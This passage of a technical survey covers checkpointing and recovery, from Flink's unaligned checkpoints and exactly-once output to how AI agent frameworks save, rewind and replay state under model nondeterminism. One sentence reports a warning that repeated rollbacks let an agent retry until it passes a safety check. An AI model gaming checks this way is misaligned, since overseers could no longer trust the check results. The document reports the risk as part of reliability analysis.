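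A snapshot that takes an hour is already old when it completes, so the program has more work to repeat after a crash. That work can add to the backpressure and delay the next snapshot further. According to Apache Flink's design proposal for a remedy, a heavily loaded program could end up making almost no progress.

The remedy, added in 2020, is the unaligned checkpoint, which is closer to Chandy and Lamport's original algorithm. As soon as the first barrier enters a process's input buffer, the process sends the barrier on ahead of the records waiting in its output buffers and saves its state together with all the records that the barrier overtook. In the example, the counter would save 3 along with a2 and a3. On a restart, each process handles its saved records before it accepts new ones.

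Unaligned checkpoints write more data, so they don't help if storage is the bottleneck. Apache Flink's *Checkpointing under backpressure* describes a compromise in which each checkpoint starts aligned and switches to unaligned if it takes longer than a set time. A barrier can't interrupt a process in the middle of a record, so one record that takes a long time to process delays even an unaligned checkpoint.

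### Coordinated and independent checkpoints compared

By 2024, virtually every production stream processor that guaranteed exactly-once processing used some form of coordinated checkpoint. Siachamis, Psarakis and colleagues (2024), in *CheckMate*, found that the reasons given for this were anecdotal, so they compared three methods in one research system:

- aligned barriers
- independent checkpoints, with a log of the messages between processes so that a restart loses none
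- communication-induced checkpoints, using the refined numbering method that Alvisi and colleagues had tested in 1999

They ran four queries from NexMark, a benchmark modelled on an online auction site, on 5 to 100 workers. Each run lasted 60 seconds at 80% of the highest rate the method could sustain, with a failure after 18 seconds.

With the load spread evenly, coordinated checkpoints did best. Up to 50 workers, they did not reduce the maximum rate in three of the four queries. Independent checkpoints reached a rate about 10% lower, and at larger scales communication-induced ones fell below half the rate of a system without checkpoints. With 100 workers, both alternatives took up to ten times as long to restart because they had to fetch logged messages. The table gives other results for 50 workers.

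| | Coordinated | Independent | Communication-induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent, relative to a run without checkpoints | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.01 | 2.49 to 2.58 |
| Checkpoints taken in the most demanding query | 2,000 | 2,399 | 2,517 |
| Checkpoints unusable in recovery, across the four queries | 0% | 0 to 3% | 0 to 4% |

The domino effect did not appear in any run. It could not have appeared in these four queries, because their records flow in only one direction. For the same reason, no checkpoint in them can lie on a zigzag cycle. The unusable checkpoints must be ones that this recovery had to skip but that recovery from a different failure might have used.

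A fifth query was a real test because it feeds its results back into its own input. It tracks which points in a changing network can be reached from given starting points. Siachamis and colleagues had expected independent checkpoints to do badly here, but only 1.4% of them were unusable, against 1.6 to 1.7% of the communication-induced ones. A loop therefore does not always cause a domino effect, though one query, run for a minute on 5 and 10 workers, is too little evidence to tell how rare the effect is. The researchers could not run this query with aligned barriers because they tested the basic version, which has no special handling for loops.

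Coordinated checkpoints did worst when the load was uneven. On 10 workers, Siachamis and colleagues raised the share of popular items in the input from 10% to 20% and then 30%. At the lower of two input rates, each increase multiplied the coordinated method's median delay and its checkpoint time by at least ten. Both stayed fairly low with the other two methods. An overloaded process sends its barrier late, and the processes after it stop reading their other inputs while they wait for it.

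The even-load results support Elnozahy and colleagues' preference for coordinated checkpoints. Under uneven load, waiting for the slowest channel adds to the overhead of writing state. Siachamis and colleagues conclude that research should concentrate on improving independent checkpoints. But they did not test unaligned checkpoints, which are also coordinated and avoid most of this waiting, so their results are stronger evidence against alignment than against coordination.

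The results also agree with the 1999 finding that communication-induced checkpointing performs poorly, but for a different reason. In 1999 the problem was the number of forced checkpoints. On streams, the method took about as many checkpoints as the independent method, but the information it attached to every message more than doubled the data sent.

Large operators have since loosened coordination in other ways. *StreamShield* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Flink at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which runs over 70,000 streaming jobs at once and sees thousands of recoveries a day. Because one failed process can make a global checkpoint of a whole job fail, ByteDance introduced checkpoints that cover separate regions of the job. For some jobs it also restarts only the failed process, which can lose a few records. Advertising and recommendation jobs can tolerate this loss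 in return for recovering in less than a second, but jobs that record tips paid to TikTok users can't. *CheckCo* (2026) addresses uneven load more directly by tying the redistribution of work between processes to Flink's checkpoints.

### Exactly-once output

Exactly-once processing protects only the state inside the system. Suppose the shop gives a prize for its sixth order. In the example, w3 was the sixth order, and the system emailed the winner before the crash. After the restart, a4 might reach the counter before w3. The final count would still be 7, but a second customer would get a winner's email.

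Some outputs are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. For example, if a program sets the database entry for Monday's orders to 7, setting it to 7 again changes nothing. Idempotence is enough for exactly-once results only if the rerun produces the same output, or if nobody acts on a result that the rerun later changes.

Otherwise, the system has to hold output back until a snapshot covers it, which is output commit again. Flink does this with two-phase commit, which Nowojski and Winters (2018), in *An Overview of End-to-End Exactly-Once Processing in Apache Flink*, explain using a process that writes results to files:

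1. Between barriers, the process writes its results to a temporary file.
2. When a barrier arrives, the process closes the file, saves the file's name and intended location as part of its state, and starts a new file for later results.
3. When the coordinator announces that the snapshot is complete, the process moves the closed file to its final location, where readers can find it.

If the program fails before the snapshot is complete, the system deletes the temporary file and produces the results again. If it fails after the snapshot is complete, the restored process finds the file's name in its state and moves the file. The process may already have moved the file before the failure, so repeating the move must be harmless. If the file is no longer in the temporary folder, the process does nothing.

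The same method works with Kafka and some databases, where a transaction replaces the temporary file. As with any coordinated checkpoint, though, readers must wait for the next snapshot to get their results.

Once the snapshot is complete, the final step must eventually succeed. The restored program will not produce the results from before the snapshot again, so they are lost if the receiving system has already discarded them. Kafka cancels transactions that stay open too long, and by default a program can't set this limit above 15 minutes. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, calculates that a program with a checkpoint every minute and a restart delay of 10 seconds can therefore survive an outage of at most 13.8 minutes. No setting in the program can extend this, so the operator has to raise the limit for the whole Kafka cluster, recover faster or give up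 transactional output.

Card payments can't use two-phase commit because the money moves as soon as the program calls the payment provider. Programs usually guard against double charges by attaching a label called an idempotency key to each payment request. If the provider receives the same key twice, it returns the original result instead of charging the customer again. But providers eventually delete old keys, so a restarted program that repeats a request hours later may charge the customer twice.

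Sharma calculates the longest possible delay between the two requests by adding the checkpoint interval, the outage length, the restart delay, the time needed to clear the backlog and the maximum lateness of the input. With a checkpoint every minute, a 45-minute outage and a 30-second restart, the total is about an hour and a half, so a key that lasts 24 hours is safe but one that lasts an hour is not. These figures are usually spread over several files and the provider's documentation, so people rarely compare them.

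To confirm that this can happen, Sharma killed running programs connected to a real Kafka system and a simulated payment provider. The provider charged customers twice when the keys had expired, but not when it kept them forever. Sharma generated the programs used in the tests, so the results don't show how common the fault is in real payment systems. Ordinary testing could easily miss it, because five-minute simulated outages would reveal only 15% of these timing faults, and finding all of them would take a 12-hour outage.

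## 2024 to 2026: what AI agent frameworks save and restore

A stream processor can save everything it needs for a restart, because its state is a set of running results and positions in an input log. An AI agent's state is spread across its conversation, the files and programs it works on, and the remote services it has changed. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent tools into three groups by whether a restore brings back the state of a workflow, the files of a project, or a whole machine.

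Programmers use LangGraph, CrewAI and two Microsoft frameworks to build workflows from several agents and tools. Claude Code, Cline and Hermes are ready-made agents that work on a user's files, often code. E2B provides sandboxes, which are isolated cloud machines where agents can run programs.

| Tool | What a checkpoint contains | When the tool saves one |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The workflow's messages and results, and which parts run next | After each step |
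| CrewAI | The agents' memory, finished tasks and their outputs | After each task, unless the programmer chooses otherwise |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The state of each part, messages waiting for the next step, pending requests, shared data | After each step |
| Microsoft AutoGen | Each agent's conversation, and whose turn it is | When the program asks |
| Claude Code | Files the agent has edited, and the conversation | Before each prompt from the user |
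| Cline | All the project's files, linked to a point in the conversation | After each use of a tool |
| Hermes | The project's files | Before a file edit or certain shell commands, if the user has turned checkpoints on |
| E2B | The disk and memory of one sandbox | When the program asks |

### Workflows that advance in steps

In LangGraph, the programmer lays out a workflow as a graph whose nodes call a model or use a tool. The nodes scheduled for a step may run in parallel, and the next step starts when all of them have finished. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a checkpoint at each boundary between steps.

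If the pricing agent and the ordering agent were two nodes in one graph, the ordering agent would start in the step after the pricing agent finished. The checkpoint between those steps would contain the price, which is in transit, and a note that the ordering agent runs next. This checkpoint is a consistent global state, and it needs no markers because the nodes already wait for each other, as processors do in AI training. Restoring an earlier checkpoint rolls both agents back together, so the domino effect can't occur within the graph.

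LangGraph also stores each node's output as soon as that node finishes. If another node in the same step fails, only the failed node has to run again.

Microsoft describes a similar design for its Agent Framework, whose checkpoints include the messages waiting for the next step. But they include the state of a component the programmer has written only if the programmer also writes code to save and restore that state.

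By default, CrewAI saves a checkpoint at the end of each task. If the crew works through its tasks in order, no result is in transit between agents at that moment. A user can also edit a finished task's output and start a new branch from there, which reruns the later tasks with the edited output. The supervisor could correct the misread price this way, and the ordering agent would redo its draft. If an automatic save fails, CrewAI logs the error and continues the run, so the latest checkpoint may be older than the user expects.

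AutoGen, Microsoft's earlier framework for teams of agents, has no such steps and saves the agents' states one after another. A comment in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat* warns that the saved state of a running team may not be consistent, and recommends saving only when the team has stopped. If AutoGen saves the pricing agent before it sends the price, and saves the ordering agent after it receives the price, the price becomes an orphan message. Chandy and Lamport's marker would make the ordering agent save its state before accepting the price.

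Stopping the team first avoids this, but some teams can't stop cleanly. An AutoGen team can include a stand-in for the user, which blocks the whole team until the user replies. Microsoft's *Human in the loop* describes a blocked team as in an unstable state that can't be saved or resumed, and recommends using the stand-in only for short waits. Custom agents also save an empty state by default, according to Microsoft's *Managing State*.

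Steps guarantee consistency only for state inside the workflow. If the pricing agent writes its quotes to a file and the ordering agent emails the supplier, going back two steps changes neither the file nor the supplier's inbox. LangGraph also keeps a separate series of checkpoints for each run history, which LangChain calls a thread. Two agents in different threads that exchange messages outside the workflow therefore save their checkpoints independently, as P and Q did.

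LangGraph can write each checkpoint before the next step starts or while that step runs, or it can write only when the whole run ends. With the second setting, a crash may lose a step whose results the next step has already used, perhaps in an email. Even with the first, everything a node does to the outside world happens before the checkpoint that records it, so none of the settings provides output commit.

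### Rewinding files

Coding agents work mainly on files, so their tools save files. Claude Code and Cline let the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files is useful when the discussion was going well but the code was not. The conversation then no longer matches the files, so the user has to tell the agent about the restore. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* describes a simpler design, in which Google's coding agent restores the files and conversation together and then proposes the same action again for the user to run, change or ignore.

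Hermes, from Nous Research, restores the files and removes at most one turn of the conversation. Suppose the agent has changed files in response to each of five requests. If the user goes back to the checkpoint from the first request, the files return to their original state, but the conversation still describes the first four rounds of changes.

Agents also change files by running shell commands, and tools differ in which of these changes they can undo. According to Claude Code's *Checkpointing*, a rewind does not restore a file that only shell commands have changed. If the agent had already edited the file with its editing tools, the rewind also undoes later changes by commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes copying the whole project after every tool use, including commands, so the copies capture changes that commands make to the project's files.

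Hermes saves a checkpoint before running any of a fixed list of commands that delete, move or overwrite files. A script that overwrites a file is not on the list. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, a normal restore skips any file whose contents differ from what Hermes last wrote with its file tools, to protect edits the user made by hand. Hermes would therefore treat a change the agent made with a shell command as a hand edit, and restoring that file would require a separate option.

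A main agent can hand part of its job to helper agents called subagents. In Claude Code, a rewind undoes most subagents' edits only in files that the main agent had already edited. Suppose the main agent adds a function to one file, and a subagent then creates a second file that calls it. Rewinding to before the function was added removes it from the first file but leaves the second file, which calls a function that no longer exists. This is an orphan effect within a single user's project. Rewinding does undo all the edits of a subagent that runs a skill (a packaged set of instructions) in the foreground, as part of the main agent's turn.

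Claude Code also doesn't normally capture edits by other sessions running at the same time. An experimental feature lets several sessions work as a team and send each other messages, but its guide lists known limitations in resuming sessions.

Cline's method has the opposite drawback because its checkpoint contains the whole project. Restoring it would also undo any work, related or not, that other agents had since done in the same folder. Nous Research suggests giving each parallel session its own working copy of the project (a Git worktree). This stops agents from overwriting each other's files, but someone eventually has to merge the copies. Shared files act as a hidden channel because saving them doesn't record which agents have read them, so none of these rewinds can find the orphans.

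### Saving the whole machine

E2B pauses a sandbox briefly and saves its disk and memory, including running programs. If several agents run entirely inside one sandbox, they stop at the same instant, and the messages between them are in the saved memory. This gives a consistent global checkpoint of those agents for the same reason that Tamir and Séquin's design did.

The pause breaks all connections between the sandbox and other machines. A model's reply in transit to the sandbox may be lost, and the program has to reconnect and resend its request. Each snapshot covers one sandbox, so agents in two sandboxes have uncoordinated checkpoints unless the programmer stops both. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, the snapshot doesn't contain the conversation. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a smaller and faster option that leaves out memory, so a sandbox created from the snapshot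 starts from its disk with no programs running.

Saving a whole machine takes more time and storage than saving a conversation. Wu and colleagues describe two research systems that reduce this overhead. Crab uses the effects visible to the operating system to decide how much to save, and DeltaBox makes it faster to save and restore files and running programs.

*AgentRewind* (2026) combines the groups by restoring the agent's conversation and environment together. It also gives the restored agent a memory of its earlier attempts so that it can try something else. By the strict definition, that memory makes the agent an orphan, since its state depends on work the rollback removed. The dependence is deliberate, and it should be harmless as long as the agent treats the memory as a record of what failed.

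### Five ways a restore can go wrong

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues published tests of five of these tools. They ran the same 347 benchmark tasks, mostly command-line work, on each tool, for a total of 1,735 runs. After each run, they restored a random checkpoint using the tool's own method and repeated the relevant later work. They counted a mismatch as a failure if it involved something that could change the task's outcome. AI agents did the analysis, and the researchers checked every case by hand and found the agents right 99.5% of the time.

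They looked for five kinds of failure:

- **Missing state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, the agent remembers that it has checked a settings file, but the restore rebuilds the file from an old template.
- **Mismatched parts.** The tool restores two parts of the agent's state from different moments. The conversation records that the tests passed, but the files date from before the fix.
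- **A changed world.** The agent relies on facts that are no longer true, such as a saved list of staff that includes someone who has left.
- **A different path.** The agent repeats a step and gets another result. A test that checks a random sample may find a fault the first time and miss it the second.
- **Unrecorded effects.** The agent has done something outside the system and has no record of it. It may request a second access key for a cloud service while the first stays active and nobody tracks it.

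The table shows how many of the 347 runs on each tool had each failure.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Mismatched parts | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 (28.2%) |
| A changed world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 (11.4%) |
| A different path | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (67.7%) |
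| Unrecorded effects | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2.3%) |

Project files can disagree with the restored conversation under LangGraph and CrewAI, even though both have zeros for mismatched parts. Neither tool saves project files, so the study counts the disagreement as missing state. Hermes and Cline restore files too, but can return them to a different point from the conversation. With any of the four tools, the agent can end up with a conversation that records an edit and a file that doesn't contain it.

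E2B had neither problem, because a snapshot of the whole sandbox captures everything inside it at the same point. Wu and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call, which is more often than many users would. About half of the E2B runs still took a different path when repeated, since a model can return a different answer when called again. Classical message logging prevents this by recording each unpredictable result, but the researchers found no general mechanism for doing so in the tools they examined.

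They also found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved states whose meaning depended on when or where someone read them. The most common were "now" (222 cases) and "current state" (178). If an agent bases a decision on "now", that decision may be wrong when the state is restored the next day, so they recommend saving the actual time, version or name.

The study is only indirect evidence about teams of agents. LangGraph and CrewAI both ran the same fixed workflow of an agent and its tools, so the results don't show whether checkpoints of several cooperating agents are consistent. The study's model also doesn't represent messages in transit separately. The 2.3% figure for unrecorded effects is low mainly because few of the benchmark tasks involve outside services, and I expect it to be much higher for agents that place orders.

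### Acting first or saving first

Wu and colleagues tested outside effects separately with 96 short workflows, each of which made a payment, sent a message, or created or changed a resource. In one version of each workflow, the agent acted and then saved a record of the action, and in the other it saved the record first. They interrupted each workflow between the two operations, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint.

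| Kind of action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when saving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

An agent that pays before saving has no record of the payment after the restart and pays again, while one that saves first has a record of a payment it never made and skips it. The rates of 94% and 97% show that the resumed workflows almost never detected the problem. The interruption always came between paying and saving, so the problem's frequency in normal use is unknown from these rates.

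Changing the order can't solve this, because the agent and the payment provider don't save their states together. Wu and colleagues recommend the remedies that stream processors use, such as transactions and idempotency keys, or a durable record of each effect. Each needs something beyond the agent's own checkpoints, and many outside services don't provide it.

### Evidence from real use

Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an action by an agent. The survey was for Kore.ai, a company that sells agent software. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how well the recovery features of 50 systems work. These were 26 coding agents, 12 other open-source systems for running agents over long periods, and 12 research systems.

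For the 38 systems outside research, the review found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in a real run, counting at most one report per feature for each system. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54, the feature failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

| Feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's own work | 15 | 1 |
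| Asking a person for approval, or letting one interrupt | 22 | 7 |
| Reading a log of what the agent did | 25 | 7 |

Some users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before they could resume a session, and others resumed without their settings. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a revert undid the main agent's edits but not its subagents' edits. Claude Code's guide warns users about the same gap. Logs never failed completely, because a person could read them to work out what had happened and repair the run.

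The reports are good evidence that rollback goes wrong in particular ways, but weak evidence of how often, so these figures are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from a user was a GitHub issue, and people usually file issues when something breaks. Another limitation is that AI agents classified the reports, although Hapuarachchi checked every final classification against its source.

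Independently of users' complaints, the review found that none of the 38 systems in practical use offered compensation, a way to offset an agent's effects on outside services. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, could clean up after a failed step, but only by undoing the framework's own changes. Three of the research systems had tested compensation, and three more described it. Hapuarachchi found 56 stated guarantees about recovery in the research systems and no public report of anyone relying on one in real work.

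Research on agents that keep information between tasks has also paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that they focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. The survey calls rollback the rarest capability.

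## 2025 and 2026: replaying an agent that may answer differently

Recovery by replay assumes piecewise determinism, which AI agents seem to break. Wu and colleagues found that agent tools generally let an agent repeat its model and tool calls after a restore, and the results may differ. But an agent can still meet the assumption if the recovery system records each unpredictable event. Most of these events pass through the harness, an ordinary program that can record them.

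| Unpredictable event | Why a rerun may differ | What the determinant must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a reply | Random sampling, and rounding on the model's server | The full text of the reply |
| A tool returns a result | The file, web page or service has changed | The result |
| The program reads the clock or draws a random number | Time has passed, or the draw differs | The value |
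| Several messages or results arrive | Networks and other agents vary in speed | The order of arrival, and any contents the sender can't reproduce |
| The provider changes the model | The new version answers differently | The replies already received, and the version's name |

A model may not produce the same reply twice, so the log has to contain the text of the reply, which a classical determinant can leave out.

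### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the program running it normally picks one at random, favouring high scores. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the program always pick the highest-scoring token, but hosted models still give varying answers to the same prompt at this setting.

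In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained the main cause. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores for possible next tokens come from long sums, which a graphics processor splits among its cores. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits the sums. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, the model may choose a different one.

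The lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor and got identical results every time, although many engineers had blamed the variation on the unpredictable order in which the cores finish. Anyone who knows every request in the batch can predict the server's output, but an agent's harness doesn't have this information, so it can record only the reply and not the cause of the variation.

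The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a similar switch between "dollars" and "euros" would matter in a purchasing agent's output.

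One changed token also affects everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and again in changing batches. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged again soon after the first difference.

### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the processor split its sums the same way for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The mode slowed the model by 34% on average, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

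The slowdown can affect everyone who shares the machine. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931, but adding one that needed a repeatable answer instead reduced it to 415.

Their alternative lets the model write at full speed, then rechecks the tokens in fixed-size blocks. The server releases tokens to the user only after this check, and returns to the last matching token if it finds a difference. This is rollback with output commit inside a single answer. More than half of the requests finished without any rollback.

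*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the batch size constant instead. It reads each prompt separately, then pads every batch to 256 places with dummy entries. It processed 15 to 324% more text per second than the batch-invariant method, but it suits busy servers, because with only one request running it became slower than that method once the batch had more than 64 places. *BlockLock* (November 2026) also keeps the batch's size and layout fixed, and doesn't guarantee the same answer at a different batch size.

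Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found gaps in the existing deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another program for running models. They checked whether the scores matched bit for bit. One test changed the batch. In another, one copy of the program wrote an answer token by token, and a second copy read the same text in one pass. An agent's server may have to do something similar after a restart, if it has discarded its stored work on the conversation and must reread it. The table gives results for the model Gemma3-4B.

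| Program and mode | Matches when the batch changed | Matches when a second copy reread the text |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, normal | 81 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

The deterministic modes can use either of two sets of low-level routines, and the table shows the one called Triton. With another model, Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every test. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

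Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and Qin and colleagues supported its design with machine-checked proofs. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' normal modes.

These guarantees cover only a fixed setup, because Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, low-level software and number format. An agent that uses a provider's model controls none of these. Even if the model were perfectly repeatable, a web search could return a different page. Recording the replies from both the model and the search avoids these problems.

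### Recording replies instead of asking again

Durable execution systems already work this way. In Temporal, a program consists of a workflow, which decides what to do next, and activities, which handle anything outside it, such as model calls, requests to other services, database queries and file access. Temporal stores each activity's result in an event history.

After a crash, the system runs the workflow code again from the start. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* describes how the system compares each command from the code with the history. If the history contains an activity's result, the workflow gets that result and the activity doesn't run again. Once the system reaches the end of the history, it runs activities normally.

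This works only if the workflow code issues the same commands in the same order every time, so it can't read the machine's clock or draw random numbers directly. Temporal provides replacements that record the value once and return it on every replay. Timers that have already run don't make the program wait again. *Best practices*, AWS's guide for its durable execution tools, also tells programmers to keep replayed code deterministic and put nondeterministic code in separate steps. Vanlightly (2025) adds that actions outside the replayed code must be safe to repeat.

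In an agent, the harness loop can be the workflow, with each model call and tool call as an activity. The agent then satisfies piecewise determinism, although its model doesn't behave predictably. Several things can still go wrong:

- **A crash between an action and its record.** If an activity finishes but the machine fails before storing the result, the system runs the activity again. For a model call, this wastes only the price of the call, because nothing has yet used the lost reply. For an email, it sends a second copy. Scale AI, a company with its own agent-building tools, warns its developers about this case and recommends an idempotency key.
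- **A rewritten request.** *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that if the model writes a request again, the wording may change, and a key calculated from the original may no longer match. If the harness stores the model's reply before carrying out the request in it, a retry uses the same text and the same key.
- **Changed code.** If a developer updates the workflow during a run, the new code may issue a command that doesn't match the history. Temporal offers a test that replays an old history with the new code and fails if they are incompatible.
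- **Lost files.** Replaying a recorded result doesn't repeat the action that produced it, so the system has to save any files the tool wrote as well, or run the tool again.

### If P asks its model again

Suppose that P and Q, from the two-process example, are agents. After its checkpoint at minute 40, P asks its model for the best price, and at minute 42 it sends the answer, 40 dollars, to Q. P fails at minute 48. A log of messages between the two agents has nothing to replay to P, but P's rerun depends on the model's reply, which is unpredictable.

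If P asks the model again, the new answer might be 45 dollars. The message that Q received at minute 43 is then an orphan, and so is Q. If the system has only checkpoints, the domino effect takes both agents back to minute 0. The result could be worse if Q's software recognises duplicates only by their sequence numbers. Q would then discard the new message as a copy of the old one, and P would continue with 45 dollars and Q with 40, without any error.

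Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, illustrate the problem with a program that flips a coin. It prints "heads", crashes, runs again and prints "tails". Either output is correct, but no correct run prints both. To avoid this after a crash, they require a process to save each unpredictable event before, or together with, any visible output or saved state that depends on it. Here, Q's checkpoint at 45 depends on the model's reply, so P should store the reply before sending its message at 42. P can then resend the same message, and Q can safely discard it and lose no work.

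Asking again can also invalidate a person's approval. If a supervisor approved the message with 40 dollars and the system keeps that approval through the rollback, it may apply to a message the supervisor has never read. Wu and colleagues call this cross-path reuse. They also warn that repeated rollbacks give an agent more chances to produce a particular answer, such as a pass on a safety check.

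### Recovering from a crash and undoing a mistake

Now suppose P didn't crash, but its model misread a currency, so the price of 40 dollars is wrong. Replaying the log would reproduce the error. To undo it, the system has to replay only up to the faulty reply, discard that reply and everything after it, and get a new reply from the model or a person. P's message of minute 42 then changes, and Q becomes an orphan even if P's log is complete.

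| | P crashed | P made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the log to replay | All of it | Everything before the mistake |
| P's message of minute 42 | The same | Different, or never sent |
| Q's work after minute 43 | Still valid | Depends on a message P has withdrawn |
| Checkpoint that P needs | The latest | One from before the mistake |

Lowell and colleagues showed that protecting against crashes can make errors impossible to undo. In their example, an unpredictable event leads a program to overwrite a pointer (a stored memory address), and the program crashes when it later uses the pointer. If the program saves its state after the event but before the overwrite, the saved state looks undamaged. But every step from there is predictable, so the restored program overwrites the pointer again. Recovery can succeed only from a state saved before the event, and only if the event then turns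 out differently.

The paper calls the steps that lead inevitably to the crash a dangerous path. Its second rule, stated without a proof, is that general-purpose recovery is guaranteed to be possible only if the program saves nothing on that path. This rule often conflicts with the rule for crashes. If the program shows output on a dangerous path, it must save its state to protect the output, but it must not save its state if it is to escape the error. Methods that record every unpredictable event, such as sender-based logging, always break the second rule. A complete log of model replies also breaks it, because every replay then repeats the misread currency.

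To see how often the rules conflict, Lowell and colleagues put programming errors into a text editor and a database. In about 35% of the crashes, the program had already saved its state after the error took effect. In studies of three other large programs, only 5 to 15% of the bugs depended on chance events such as timing, so most would recur in any rerun. From these figures, Lowell and colleagues estimated that general-purpose recovery fails for at least 90% of application crashes, though they admitted that applying bug statistics from some programs to others was questionable. Recovery from operating system errors failed much less often, in 15% of cases for the editor and 3% for the database.

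An agent's mistake may be easier to recover from than a programming error, because asking the model again can give a different answer. But Lowell and colleagues assumed that a faulty program would crash before producing wrong output, and an agent often continues after a mistake with no sign of an error. Many of its mistakes also have causes that are still present in a rerun. If the instructions tell the pricing agent to treat every quote as dollars, asking again won't help until somebody changes them.

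*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restore would have repeated. A language model made these judgements after reading each run, so the counts are approximate.

### Errors found late

In the same study, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run with these values, the error enters at step 18 and shows at step 85. If the system saves a checkpoint every ten steps, all the checkpoints from step 20 to step 80 contain the error, so a system that keeps only the latest one has no clean state to return to.

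The number of checkpoints to keep depends on how long an error can go unnoticed. If the system saves every *T* steps and an error can take up to *L* steps to show, it needs

⌈*L*/*T*⌉ + 1

checkpoints, where the brackets mean rounding up. With *L* = 67 and *T* = 10, that is eight. Agents that save independently may need more, because the clean checkpoints must also be consistent with each other. Tools differ in how many they keep. According to Wu and colleagues, Hermes keeps at most 20 per project by default, while LangGraph and Cline set no default limit.

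A complete log reduces the number of checkpoints needed. With one clean checkpoint and every later determinant, the system can rebuild the agent's conversation at any step before the error without calling the model. But as the run continues, the log grows and replay from the beginning takes longer. AWS advises storing references to large data instead of the data itself, which works only if the data stays available and unchanged.

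Finding errors sooner also helps. Lowell and colleagues recommend checking for errors immediately before each save, much as Randell's acceptance test checked results before a program moved on. Agents may have enough information for such a check. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

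## 2026: agents that share files, and the older problem of hidden channels

Recovery systems mostly find orphans by following messages, but agents often influence each other without sending any. Suppose the pricing agent writes its price of 40 dollars to a shared file, and the ordering agent later reads the file and drafts an order. When the supervisor rolls back the pricing agent, the recovery system finds no message between the two agents, so it leaves the ordering agent with the wrong price. The file is a hidden channel, which lets one process influence another in a way the recovery system does not track.

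### The dispute of 1993

Hidden channels became central to an argument about Isis, a system that Kenneth Birman of Cornell University helped build. Isis could deliver messages to a group of processes in an order that respected Lamport's happened-before relation. *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993) argued that such a system tracks only messages, while many processes, perhaps most, also interact in other ways.

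In one of their examples, a factory runs two copies of its control program, which share a database. A request to start processing a batch reaches one copy, and a request to stop soon reaches the other. Each copy updates the database and then announces the result. The database records the start before the stop, but neither copy has sent the other a message, so the two announcements are concurrent in Lamport's sense. Another computer may receive "stop" before "start" and conclude that the factory is still processing the batch.

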